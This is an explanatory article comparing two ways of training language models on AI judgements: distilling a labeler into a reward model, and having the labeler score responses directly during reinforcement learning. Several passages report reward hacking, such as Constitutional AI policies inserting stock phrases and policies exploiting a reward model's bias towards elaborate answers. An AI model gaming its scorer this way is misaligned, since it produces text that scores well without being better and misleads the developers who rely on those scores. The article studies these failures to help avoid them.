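# Reward-model distillation and direct AI feedback: two ways to train a language model on another model's judgements

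## How AI judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning is one of the last stages in building a chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude. The model writes responses, a scorer gives each one a number, and the training algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. For the first such models, the scores were based on human judgements. Many scores are now based on the judgements of another AI model, called the labeler, which is usually large and assesses how good each response is.

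Developers can use a labeler's judgements in two ways. In the distilled route, they collect a fixed set of judgements and train a smaller model to reproduce them, and the smaller model then does all the scoring. In the direct route, they skip the smaller model, and the labeler itself scores every response during reinforcement learning. The two routes share most of their components.

### One step of reinforcement learning

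The model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for anything that picks an action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The policy gives every possible next token a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. The reward is one number for how good a response is, and it normally comes only at the end. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), the Google paper that named the two routes, gives every token but the last a reward of zero and gives the last token the reward for the whole response.

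A training step starts with a batch of prompts. The policy writes responses to them, with some randomness so that the same prompt can produce different answers, and the scorer attaches a reward to each. The algorithm then subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the reward that the policy usually earns on that prompt. What remains is the advantage. If it is positive, the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that the tokens of that response become more probable, and if it is negative, less probable. A larger advantage means a larger adjustment. Slightly simplified, the loss that Lee and colleagues minimise for one response is

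$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\bigl(R - V(x, y_{<t})\bigr),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, $\pi_\theta$ the policy, $R$ the reward and $V$ the baseline. Without the baseline, a scorer that gave only positive numbers would push up every response in the batch, poor ones included.

This step works the same way wherever the reward comes from. The scorer can be a rule, a small network, or a very large model that writes a page of reasoning before giving a grade.

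The baseline used to come from a second network, the value model, which developers trained alongside the policy to predict rewards. This network is typically about as large as the policy itself, so *DeepSeekMath* (2024) proposes replacing it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs less memory and computation. The policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and their average reward serves as the baseline. The algorithm subtracts this average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Four responses with rewards of 1, 1, 3 and 3 have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. The *DeepSeekMath* run used about 144,000 mathematics questions with 64 responses to each, so a single pass through the questions required about 9.2 million rewards.

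One more term belongs in the objective. The scorer is a stand-in for quality, and a policy under enough pressure to raise its score can end up writing text that scores well and reads badly. The name for this is reward hacking. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, ran into a mild case: policies that they had trained for too long put stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" into their answers to most hostile prompts. The usual precaution is a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from. Lee and colleagues maximise the expected value of

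$$(1-\beta)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\bigr).$$

The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty (0.05 in their experiments). *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the penalty when training on mathematics problems, where a rule checks the answer and there is no learned scorer to exploit.

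### Reward models

No such rule exists for most of what people ask of a chat model. Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary, but most people can read two summaries and say which they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds a scorer from such choices. Annotators read a prompt $x$ with two responses and pick one, which gives a dataset of triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the rejected one.

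The reward model learns from these triples to score responses. It usually starts as an ordinary language model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that developers convert it by replacing the layer that outputs next-token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. The converted model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score in one pass, without generating text.

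The annotators never supplied any numbers, though, only choices. The bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In its classic use each player in a tournament has a hidden strength, and the chance that one player beats another depends on the difference between their strengths. Put responses in place of players and scores in place of strengths, and the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then minimises

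$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\bigr)$$

averaged over the dataset.

The loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred response clearly higher than the other response, and large when it scores it clearly lower. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the model's implied probability for the annotator's choice is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The weight on the correction to the scores falls from 0.88 in this last case to 0.5 for a tie and 0.12 when the preferred response is 2 points ahead, so pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin have little further influence.

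The classic theory behind the tournament comparison concerns how well one can estimate the strengths of a fixed list of players who meet repeatedly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) observes that this theory does not carry over directly, because one network has to score every possible pairing of prompt and response. Annotators will have seen almost none of those pairings, so a reward model is useful only as far as it generalises from its training comparisons to text that nobody compared.

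The loss contains scores only as differences between two responses to the same prompt, so adding 100 points to every response to one prompt and 7 points to every response to another does not change it. *Poolwise* (2026) extends this argument to any quantity that is constant across the responses to a prompt. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores on the same prompt. It is better than a 2 on that prompt but can't be compared with a 3 on a different one.

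A reward model trained on comparisons may add a different constant to its scores for each prompt, but this is mostly harmless for reinforcement learning. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which removes the constant. *DeepSeekMath* similarly argues that scoring relative to a group suits reward models because they learn from comparisons between responses to the same question. The constants matter when someone pools scores across prompts, for instance to keep only the best tenth of a dataset. A reward model fitted to absolute ratings does not have this problem in the same form, because the regression loss pulls its average score for each prompt towards the average rating, as *Poolwise* also shows.

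In RLHF, people supply judgements at the start, typically tens of thousands of labels, and a model supplies the reward on every step afterwards. Bai and colleagues remark that RLHF had in this sense already moved partway towards AI supervising AI.

### Distillation

The idea of training a small model to imitate a large one is older than training on AI judgements and came from a different problem. Around 2015, the best classifiers were often groups of large networks, which were too slow to serve to many users. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network (the student) to match the outputs of a larger model (the teacher), and named the technique distillation.

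The student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities. An ordinary label, called a hard label, identifies a picture only as a BMW. A soft label gives the teacher's probability for every possible answer, including a tiny chance that the picture shows a garbage truck and a far smaller chance that it shows a carrot. The ratios between the probabilities of the wrong answers show how similar the teacher treats different things as being, and the student gets this information with every example.

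Experiments on handwritten digits by Hinton and colleagues suggest how much information soft labels can carry. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 when trained in the ordinary way, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft labels. (This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of distillation, because only the large network was trained with regularisation, techniques that keep a network from memorising its training data.) In another trial, they removed every 3 from the student's training images, so it could learn about 3s only from the teacher's soft labels for other digits, which included varying small probabilities of being a 3. After they corrected a single parameter that made the student answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

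People now use "distillation" more loosely. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, a set of course slides on training with AI-generated data, distinguishes a technical meaning from an everyday one. In the technical sense, the student matches the teacher's full output distribution. In the everyday sense, a weaker model trains on anything a stronger model has produced. A reward model that learns from a labeler's judgements is a student in the everyday sense whatever form the judgements take, and in something close to the technical sense if they are soft, such as 60% for response A and 40% for response B. It learns to reproduce the labeler's judgements but gains none of the labeler's ability to write. With only two options, a soft label also carries much less information than in Hinton's case, because it can show how close the choice was but not how wrong answers resemble each other.

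### From Constitutional AI to two named routes

Anthropic made the first large use of AI judgements for training chat models in December 2022, when Bai and colleagues set out to train a harmless assistant without having people label harmful outputs. They used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and had a language model produce another 182,831 for harmlessness. For each of these, the model read a conversation, two candidate responses marked A and B, and an instruction drawn at random from a set of sixteen principles, one of which asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the probabilities the model gave to A and B as a soft label, rather than having it write out a verdict. A single reward model, trained on the human and AI comparisons together, then supplied the reward.

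They called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, and already described it as distilling the labeler's interpretation of the principles into the reward model. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels. The comparison was slightly uneven because these crowdworkers were told to mark down evasive answers, whereas annotators had tended to reward such answers when the older human labels were collected.

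The direct route has a separate origin in *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-3's judgements as rewards without training a reward model. The researchers gave GPT-3 a description of a task, a user's objective (as a phrase or a few examples) and a text account of what an agent had just done, then asked whether this met the objective. A short program turned a yes into a reward of 1 and a no into 0. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024), a survey, identifies this as the first study to use a large language model to design an agent's rewards. The agents were small systems, very unlike chat assistants, that learned to accept or refuse splits of a sum of money, play simple two-player games, and haggle over books, hats and balls in a chosen style.

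In the haggling task, GPT-3's rewards were right about 90% of the time, against 50% for a small model that learned to predict rewards from the same three examples. The small model needed hundreds more examples to catch up. It learned from the user's examples rather than from GPT-3's judgements, so the comparison does not show that direct feedback works better than distillation. The paper does show that a prompt alone can serve as a reward function. For the two simpler tasks, Kwon and colleagues had limited resources for querying GPT-3, so they had it answer in batches and saved the answers to use as rewards.

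In a paper that first appeared in 2023, Lee and colleagues compared both methods for language models and named them canonical RLAIF and direct-RLAIF, or d-RLAIF. In canonical RLAIF, the labeler compares pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from those comparisons and then scores the policy's responses. They describe training a reward model on AI labels as "a form of model distillation". In d-RLAIF, the labeler grades each response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. In their experiments, d-RLAIF did at least as well as canonical RLAIF.

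Lambert recalls some early debate about whether AI feedback worked well, but says it eventually became the default, partly because an AI judgement costs less than a cent while a human one costs one to ten dollars or more. The labeling method has also changed. Bai's team mostly read the probabilities of two letters, whereas a modern labeler often writes out its reasoning before choosing.

### Before training or during it

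Both routes can use the same labeler with the same prompt, but they use it at different times. In reward-model distillation, the labeler makes a predetermined number of judgements before reinforcement learning begins, and it never grades the responses the policy generates during training. In direct AI feedback, the labeler grades every response the policy generates throughout training, and each training step has to wait for those grades.

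The choice between distillation and direct feedback depends on expense and speed, quality, and resistance to exploitation. Developers have to consider both the price of the judgements and the time that training spends waiting for them. A distilled reward model copies its labeler imperfectly, and the lower accuracy may or may not produce a noticeably worse policy. With either method, the policy will drift towards whatever its scorer overrates, and it is not clear from the mechanism alone whether it will exploit a small fixed network or a large prompted model sooner. These considerations are related, because price and speed affect which labeler a developer can use. Lee and colleagues used the largest model in Google's PaLM 2 family for most of their distilled runs and one of the smallest when the labeler had to score during training.

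## The case for distilling the labeler into a smaller reward model

Reinforcement learning needs a great many judgements, and careful ones take a lot of time and compute. With distillation, the labeler judges only a limited set of responses, and a smaller reward model trained on those labels judges the rest. How well this works depends on how the developer collects the labels and how much of the labeler's judgement the smaller model learns.

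### Collecting the labels

Lee and colleagues started from public datasets of human comparisons, set the human choices aside, and had PaLM 2 L, the large version of a Google model, judge the same pairs. The summarisation dataset had about 92,000 comparisons, each with a Reddit post and two summaries of it.

The labeler's prompt contained instructions, in some versions a few solved examples, then the post with its two summaries, and finally a string such as "Preferred Response=". The researchers took the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token, as Bai's team had done with the letters A and B, and rescaled them to sum to 1. If "1" has a probability of 0.56 and "2" a probability of 0.24, with the remainder spread over other tokens, the rescaled preference is 0.7 to 0.3.

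The researchers could also ask the labeler to explain which summary is better, then add its explanation to the prompt before reading the two probabilities. With detailed instructions, adding this step raised the labeler's agreement with human annotators on summaries from 77.4% to 78.0%. Sampling several explanations and averaging the resulting preferences lowered agreement.

The order of the two responses also affects the labeler's verdict, an effect known as position bias. Lee and colleagues measured it by presenting each pair twice, once in each order. A labeler that judged only content would pick the same response both times. Instead, PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, the smaller PaLM 2 S for 21%, and the much smaller PaLM 2 XS for 56%. In those cases, PaLM 2 L chose the first position 94% of the time, while S and XS chose the second 91% and 99% of the time.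 A fixed correction against the first response would therefore have reduced the bias in PaLM 2 L but increased it in the other two.

The remedy is to query the labeler in both orders and average the two preferences. If a labeler always puts 0.9 on the second response, it gives response A 0.1 when A comes first and 0.9 when A comes second. The average is 0.5, which is a tie instead of an arbitrary label. Averaging doubles the number of queries, and it can't supply judgement that the labeler lacks. PaLM 2 XS, for example, agreed with human annotators on only 62.7% of the summary pairs.

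### Training on soft labels

The reward model, or student, now learns from the averaged preference. Write $p$ for the labeler's averaged preference for response A, and $d$ for the student's score for A minus its score for B. The student's own probability for A is $\sigma(d)$, and training minimises the cross-entropy between the two:

$$-p\,\log \sigma(d) \;-\; (1-p)\,\log\bigl(1-\sigma(d)\bigr).$$

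With $p = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry loss from ordinary reward modelling.

Suppose the labeler gives A a preference of 0.7 when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, so the average, 0.6, is the label. A student that scores A 0.2 points above B predicts 0.55 and has a loss of 0.678. The loss is lowest at a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, where the student predicts exactly 0.6, but it is still 0.673 because the label is uncertain. Widening the gap further, to 1, raises the prediction to 0.73 and the loss to 0.713.

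If the researchers had used a hard label, rounding 0.6 up to a choice of A, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, however large it became. The correction at a gap of 0.2 would also be nine times as strong (0.45 instead of 0.05). With hard labels, the student therefore learns as much from a near tie as from a clear preference, and soft labels prevent this.

### What a finished reward model offers

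The most important advantage is that the labeler can be very large. It finishes its work before reinforcement learning starts, so, as Lee and colleagues point out, using an even larger one need not be prohibitively expensive. Their own reward models show that the student benefits. A student trained on summary labels from PaLM 2 L agreed with held-out human choices 74.2% of the time, and one trained on labels from PaLM 2 XS only 66.4%. (A more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy, however.)

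The same reasoning applies to other ways of using more compute on each judgement. The labeler can reason at length, answer several times, or consist of several models. *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) describes a system of several AI agents that evaluates creative writing and produces a preference dataset. A reward model trained on that dataset then scores the output of a policy with 7 billion parameters. Running all the agents on every response during training would have taken much more compute.

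Scoring is also quick. The reward model needs only one forward pass because it processes all the tokens of an existing text in parallel. *RRC* (2026) calls such models discriminative, as opposed to generative reward models, which write out their evaluation. In the standard recipe, described in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the score comes from the last token of the response, and the outputs at earlier tokens go unused. A judge that writes 500 tokens of reasoning needs roughly 500 more passes, one after another, each through a larger network.

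A developer can also test the reward model before reinforcement learning begins. The usual test is a benchmark of response pairs in which the better response is known, and the score is the percentage of pairs where the reward model ranks that response higher. If the reward model does badly, developers can retrain it on pairs chosen to fix the weakness. They can run the same test on a prompted labeler, but if the labeler is behind an API, they can mostly just reword the prompt to improve a bad result.

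Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this repeatedly in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They trained a reward model, found the human-verified pairs that it ranked wrongly, searched a large pool for similar pairs, had language models label those, and trained again, for eight rounds. They also compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench, the standard test, did not consistently go with better results on newer benchmarks, which is a reason not to rely on any single benchmark.

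Once the reward model passes validation, its weights can stay fixed. Developers can then use the same scorer across runs to compare two training algorithms or two sets of prompts. A hosted labeler, by contrast, may change between runs. Lee and colleagues warn that others may not be able to reproduce their results exactly, because the PaLM 2 models available through Google's cloud service are subject to change. Developers can avoid this problem by running an open-weight labeler on their own machines. The drawback of a fixed reward model is that it becomes stale as the policy changes.

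A reward model is also easy to share, because it is a file of weights. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for turning a base model into an assistant, includes a stage of reinforcement learning on general conversation. The reward in this stage comes from an 8-billion-parameter reward model published by Liu and colleagues. The Rufus-Air developers took only the prompts from a public dataset of human comparisons and used the reward model to score their policy's responses, so they did not have to pay for a labeler or collect any labels for this stage. They found the scores noisy, in that a higher score did not always mean a better response, and they added a penalty for length.

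### Developers who distil

The best-known recent example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Rules could check its answers to mathematics and coding problems, but general questions needed a reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses that the company's earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, had labeled.

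DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order each time, and the developers averaged the results. They then kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1 point. Lee and colleagues handled near-ties differently, keeping weak preferences as soft labels. The DeepSeek developers also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses similar across the dataset, so that the reward model could not simply learn to favour long answers.

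Repeated querying seems to have improved DeepSeek-V3's judgements. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model scored 87.0% on RewardBench with one answer per pair and 89.6% with a vote over six answers. For PaLM 2, averaging over several explanations lowered agreement, which suggests that developers should test repeated querying on each labeler.

R1's reward model had the same architecture as R1, with an added layer for the score, so it saved computation by not generating text rather than by being smaller. The developers added general prompts and this kind of reward only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because they had found that longer training on that reward could lead to reward hacking.

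Liu and colleagues work on a far larger scale. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after checking. Human annotators verified a small share using search engines and other tools. Language models judged many of the others, prompted with similar pairs that humans had already verified. For most of the pool, the researchers did not relabel pairs whose existing label matched the current reward model's ranking.

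The resulting reward models have from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over seven benchmarks, GPT-4o as a prompted judge scored 70.4, the smallest reward model 70.9, and the best standard 8-billion-parameter one 85.8. This is the strongest published evidence here that a small fixed scorer can match or beat a large prompted one, but GPT-4o dates from 2024 and does not reason before it answers. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 86.2 at its highest effort setting, against 80.0 for the same 8-billion-parameter reward model. The reward model did better on knowledge questions (76.6 against 67.5) and much worse on coding (78.6 against 100).

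The AI labels also contributed less than the headline result suggests. Liu and colleagues compared ways of filtering new pairs in the first round of their procedure. Filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which they say could be chance, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-verified examples raised the score by 0.9 points over using the models alone. The researchers suspect that their labelers may not have been good enough. The project is better evidence for using a small fixed scorer than for training one on AI judgements alone.

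### How much a small student learns

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers a response with the probability that an AI does. Any bias or overconfidence in the labeler then distorts what the policy learns. Distillation in turn replaces the labeler's preference with the smaller reward model's estimate of it, and the policy learns only from that estimate.

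Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*, measured how much harm this does and tried to reduce it. Their student was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and their main teacher was GPT-4o. They took 10,000 instructions from a public dataset and ignored its labels. Four open models wrote responses, the researchers picked two at random for each instruction, and the teacher scored both to decide which was better. Plain distillation trains the student on these choices with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the researchers' method adds three things to it.

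Two responses from different models usually differ in length, formatting and tone as well as quality, so the student can learn to reward the wrong features. To avoid this, the teacher explains what is wrong with the rejected response and edits it as lightly as possible into a good one. In the paper's example, someone wants the last element of a Python list called L. The rejected answer recommends L[0], which is the first element, so the teacher replaces it with L[-1] and changes nothing else. The student trains on these pairs of rejected and edited responses together with the original pairs.

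Another addition concerns the strength of each preference. The teacher gives both responses a score $s$ from 1 to 10, and the student learns to reproduce the difference between them by minimising

$$\Bigl[\bigl(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\bigr)-\bigl(s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)\bigr)\Bigr]^2.$$

If the teacher scores the responses 8 and 5, the target gap is 3. A student with a gap of 2 has a loss of 1, and a student with a gap of 5 has a loss of 4. When a teacher scores an edited pair from scratch, it often gives both responses the same score because they are nearly identical. Zhou and colleagues therefore show the teacher its own critique and the rejected response's earlier score, and have it score the edited version relative to that score. In a test with another teacher, the open model Qwen3-14B, this raised the student's RewardBench score from 75.8 to 78.7. They keep an edited pair only if the two scores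 differ by more than 3 points.

The last addition is a regulariser, a second training objective that helps the student keep its general language ability while it learns to score. The student keeps its original next-token layer beside the new scoring layer and also trains to predict the teacher's responses. If the teacher's token probabilities are available and both models use the same vocabulary, the student also learns to match those probabilities, which is distillation in Hinton's original sense. GPT-4o does not provide them in full, so when it is the teacher, the student learns from the text alone.

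The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, with GPT-4o as the teacher. Each row from "plain distillation" to "with the regulariser" adds one component to the row before it. The soft-label row is a separate method that Zhou and colleagues tested for comparison.

| Scorer | RewardBench | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels only | 71.6 | 89.3 | 58.8 | 22.2 |
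| Plain distillation | 70.3 | 91.9 | 62.3 | 13.6 |
| With score margins | 72.7 | 90.9 | 61.9 | 19.0 |
| With edited pairs | 76.8 | 79.8 | 61.8 | 34.6 |
| With the regulariser (full method) | 79.5 | 86.4 | 64.8 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o itself | 82.4 | 83.8 | 70.9 | 48.2 |

On RewardBench, the full method recovers about three quarters of what plain distillation loses. Soft labels on their own recover little, about one point.

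Results on RM-Bench, which varies the style of responses separately from their correctness, are less favorable. The longer or more elaborately formatted response is correct in its easy pairs and incorrect in its hard pairs. Random guessing would score 50% on either. The plainly distilled student scores 13.6% on hard pairs, so it picks the more elaborate wrong answer about six times out of seven. On easy pairs, it beats its own teacher. It has evidently learned a much stronger preference for style than GPT-4o has. The edited pairs do most to correct this, as expected, since style barely differs within them. They also lower the student's score on easy pairs, which its preference for style had inflated.

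Its small size is only part of the reason. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model, with the same plain loss, on the dataset's original response pairs and their existing high-quality labels, it scored 43.2% on hard pairs, not far below GPT-4o. Most of the difference came from the choice of pairs and the quality of the labels.

The full method also did better in other tests. With only 1,000 instructions, the plainly distilled student fell to 50.3 on RewardBench, while the full method reached 76.1. On IFBench, which tests whether a scorer detects when a response breaks a specific instruction, the student scored 57.9 and GPT-4o 50.8, so a student can sometimes beat its teacher. The old weakness reappeared on a benchmark of known judging biases, where the student scored 57.5 and GPT-4o 70.0. On the pairs that test for a bias towards length, the student was right 17.7%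 of the time and GPT-4o 44.1%.

Zhou and colleagues then used the reward models for reinforcement learning on Llama-3-8B, an open model. They ran three training algorithms, including GRPO, on two sets of prompts. Their main measure was the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares the policy's responses with those of a reference model. The starting policy's win rate was 8.9%. Training with the plainly distilled reward model, which had a severe style bias, raised it to between 13.8% and 18.3%. The full method added another 1.9 to 2.7 points in each of the six settings, so plain distillation accounted for most of the improvement.

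GPT-4o was both the teacher and the judge in these results, and it may favour a policy trained on its preferences more than other readers would. In a smaller test, five human experts rated customer-service responses for an online shop on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.1 before reinforcement learning, 3.4 with plain distillation and 3.5 with the full method. The paper calls the last step a large margin, which overstates a difference of a tenth of a point. None of the runs used GPT-4o itself as the source of reward, so they don't show how much a policy loses when the student provides the reward instead.

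A scorer that is fast, fixed and cheap to run is worth the remaining gap of 2.9 points on RewardBench. The gap of 16 points on hard pairs matters more, because a policy in training can change its style far more easily than it can become more accurate. If the reward model picks the more elaborate wrong answer in two out of three such pairs, the policy can easily raise its reward by writing more elaborate answers that are no more accurate. GPT-4o would also be a weak safeguard, since it does no better than chance on these pairs.

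A defender of distillation can reply that 10,000 instructions are very few. Liu and colleagues' smallest reward model, with a fifth of the parameters of Zhou's student, scores 54.8% on the same hard pairs, and their best standard one scores 86.5%. Comparisons between the two papers are rough (GPT-4o averages about 68 on RM-Bench in one and 73 in the other), but test conditions are unlikely to explain a difference this large. The reply is a good one, but the method it supports takes much more work than prompting a labeler and copying its answers, since Liu's team needed 26 million pairs and careful human checking to reach those scores.

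## The case for letting the labeler score during training

Direct AI feedback doesn't use a distilled reward model, so it adds no imitation errors to the labeler's own. But the labeler is a language model, which produces text, and reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward. Methods for getting that reward differ mainly in what they ask the labeler for.

### A grade from 1 to 10

Lee and colleagues ask for a grade. Their prompt for summaries describes the labeler as an expert rater and requests a score from 1 to 10, "with 1 being awful and 10 being a perfect SUMMARY". Then come the Reddit post, the summary and the word "SCORE:". The next token would be the grade, so the labeler doesn't have to write anything. The researchers read off the probability of each of the ten grades, rescale these probabilities to sum to 1, and take the expected value:

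$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid x, y).$$

Suppose the labeler gives grade 6 a probability of 0.2, grade 7 a probability of 0.5 and grade 8 a probability of 0.3. The expected score is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. Lee and colleagues rescale this score to lie between −1 and 1. If the rescaling is linear, so that 1 becomes −1 and 10 becomes 1, the reward is 2(7.1 − 1)/9 − 1 = 0.36. The policy receives this reward at the last token of its response, where a reward model's score would have gone, and the rest of the training step stays the same.

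Using the most likely grade would be simpler, but it would discard small differences between responses. Suppose a second response has probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 on the same grades. Its expected value is 6.9, which is 0.2 below the first response's, but the most likely grade for both is 7. If every response in a GRPO group gets a 7, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Drawing a grade at random from the labeler's probabilities would preserve the difference only on average. A random draw for the first response has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, which would usually hide a difference of 0.2. The expected value is the average that many draws would approach, and computing it takes one forward pass. It requires access to the labeler's token probabilities, which not every hosted model offers.

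Grading one response at a time also removes position bias, because the labeler never sees two responses in order. This was useful in Lee and colleagues' direct runs, which used PaLM 2 XS, a model that had shown a strong position bias in pairwise comparisons. But the labeler then has to apply the same standard to every response without seeing the others.

### A single yes or no

Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask for a single word. Their policies solve mathematics problems, and the judge reads the whole solution under a prompt that permits only "Yes" or "No". The reward comes from the probabilities of these two tokens:

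$$r = \begin{cases} \sigma(u) & \text{if } \sigma(u) \ge a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad u = \frac{\log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No})}{\tau}.$$

With the temperature $\tau$ at 1, $\sigma(u)$ is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the reward is 0.75. A temperature of 2 would bring it closer to 0.5, at 0.63. The threshold $a$ sets the reward for weak approvals to zero.

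The case for a probability over a bare verdict is the same as with grades. Two wrong solutions may both get a "No", but if the judge is nearly certain about one and in doubt about the other, the probabilities can show which came closer. (A high threshold gives up some of this.)

Before any training, Shen and colleagues tested how well such rewards separate good solutions from bad ones. They sampled 200 questions from each dataset, paired a correct solution with an incorrect one for each question, and counted how often the correct one got the higher reward. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the yes/no reward was right for 88.0% of pairs on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 93.0% on SVAMP, a similar set. When the same model was given a reference solution and wrote a grade from 1 to 10, it was right for 86.5% and 87.5%. The difference on GSM8K is only three pairs, so it could easily be chance,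 but the yes/no reward at least matched the grade without needing a reference solution.

The rewards also improved performance in training, with some qualifications. A policy with 125 million parameters started at 21.8% on GSM8K. Reinforcement learning on 7,356 problems with known answers raised this to 30.5%, and the judge's reward alone raised it to 33.1%. The run with the judge had far more data, about 385,000 questions generated by GPT-4, but this is a fair advantage because a judge needs no answer key. However, the policy reached 36.0% when a rule checked its answers to those questions against GPT-4's own solutions. Shen and colleagues say that their rewards beat this baseline, but only runs that also used a separately trained scorer did so. The best of these runs reached 40.7%.

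The results on competition mathematics are clearer. The judge has to read solutions of around 10,000 tokens but doesn't have to write them. With a 9-billion-parameter judge as the only source of reward, a 0.6-billion-parameter policy improved from 9.2% to 15.5% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for American school students. Training it instead on 919 older problems with known answers raised its score to 10.7%.

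### Checklists

A grade or a yes/no leaves it to the labeler to decide what matters in a response. A developer can take over that decision by writing a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each, usually specific to one prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into a reward for medical and scientific questions. The judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

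$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, the mistakes to avoid, have a weight of 0.9 and count as met when the response avoids them.

In a short rubric with two essential criteria, one important, one optional and one pitfall, the weights add up to 3.9. A response that misses only the optional criterion scores 3.6/3.9 = 0.92, and one that misses only an essential criterion scores 2.9/3.9 = 0.74. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes pitfalls as undesirable properties with negative weights and gives the response credit equal to the weight's absolute value when the property is absent, which is equivalent.

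The check can give partial credit. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines the reward as a weighted sum of scores, one for each criterion. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, the judge gives 0 to 4 points per criterion. The weighted average of these points is the largest part of the reward, which also covers format, citations and tool use.

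Gunjal and colleagues had about 20,000 prompts in each field, so they used GPT-4o and o3-mini to write the rubrics, with 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, based on a reference answer. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a template for instructing the rubric-writing model. The template requires that a judge be able to answer each criterion on its own with yes, part or no. It also calls for little overlap between criteria, so that a response doesn't lose points twice for one mistake, and for criteria that a policy can't satisfy with keywords or length alone.

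Gunjal and colleagues tested what a rubric adds by training Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and evaluating it on 1,000 others. The rubric runs in this comparison used a variant in which the judge reads the whole rubric and then gives one grade from 1 to 10.

| What the judge had in front of it during training | HealthBench score |
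|---|---|
| The prompt and response only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The plain grade, which is close to the d-RLAIF method, came last by a wide margin. A reference answer alone added almost eight points, so much of the improvement did not need a rubric. The weakest rubric variant beat grading against a reference by only 0.3 points, although Gunjal and colleagues write that the improvement is significant. The table supports the conclusion that a judge does much better with something specific to check against, and that a rubric made from a good answer works best among the options tried here.

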